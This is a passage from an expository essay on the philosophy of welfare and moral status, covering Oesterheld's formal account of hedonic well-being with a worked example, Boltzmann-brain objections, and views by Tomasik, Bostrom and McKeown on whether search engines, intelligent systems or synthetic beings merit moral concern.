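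Some utilitarians care about happiness instead. Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, adapts his formula to the theory that happiness is believing that one's preferences are satisfied. He replaces u(h) with E[u(h) | x], the value one would expect u to have if one knew only that x exists:

Σᵤ P(u | x at i) × E[u(h) | x]

His example is Anna, who wants to preserve the environment. What she has read and seen has left traces in her brain, and if these indicate that the environment is in a poor state, the new formula counts her as unhappy. Suppose that this goal has a probability of 0.9, that the environment really scores 0.8 out of 1, and that the traces in her brain indicate a score of only 0.3. Leaving aside her other goals, the first formula gives her a welfare of 0.72 and the new one gives 0.27.

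Oesterheld acknowledges that people don't draw every conclusion their brains would support. A driver who knows the accident statistics may still feel far safer than those statistics justify, and so be happier than the formula implies. Boltzmann brains, which form by chance in empty space, create another problem. If a universe lasts so long that a copy of Anna's brain almost certainly appears at some point, whatever happens to the forests, then its existence is hardly evidence about the forests. Her happiness would depend on how often such brains form, which can't be right.

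Even a perfect account of belief and desire might leave out feeling. Philosophers disagree about whether suffering has to be an experience. *Why we should be experientialists about suffering* argues that it does, against those who think objective damage can be enough. A search engine acts as if it wanted to find what its users are looking for, so Tomasik considers giving such systems a tiny amount of moral concern. Someone who thinks only experience matters can accept that a search engine has a goal and still give it no moral concern.

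Tomasik expects highly intelligent systems to be conscious in some way, but he quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who raises the possibility of a brilliant technological civilisation in which nobody feels anything. McKeown, in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, thinks that what a being wants to do and how its body lets it act are morally relevant, as well as consciousness and self-awareness. The tests for agents in a Life grid wouldn't settle this dispute, because they all concern what a system does or would do.

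A being can also feel without being able to act effectively. Tomasik imagines someone who desperately wants to see a loved one who has died, and asks whether the desire matters less because it can't be fulfilled. Surely it doesn't. But Oesterheld's formula gives a goal more weight the better a pattern serves it, so it would give little weight to a paralysed patient's goal of relieving severe pain. Someone choosing a pattern to stop the pain would never pick a brain that was in pain and couldn't move. One could apply the formula as if the brain were in a healthy body, where it would call for help, but then someone has to decide which surroundings count as normal.
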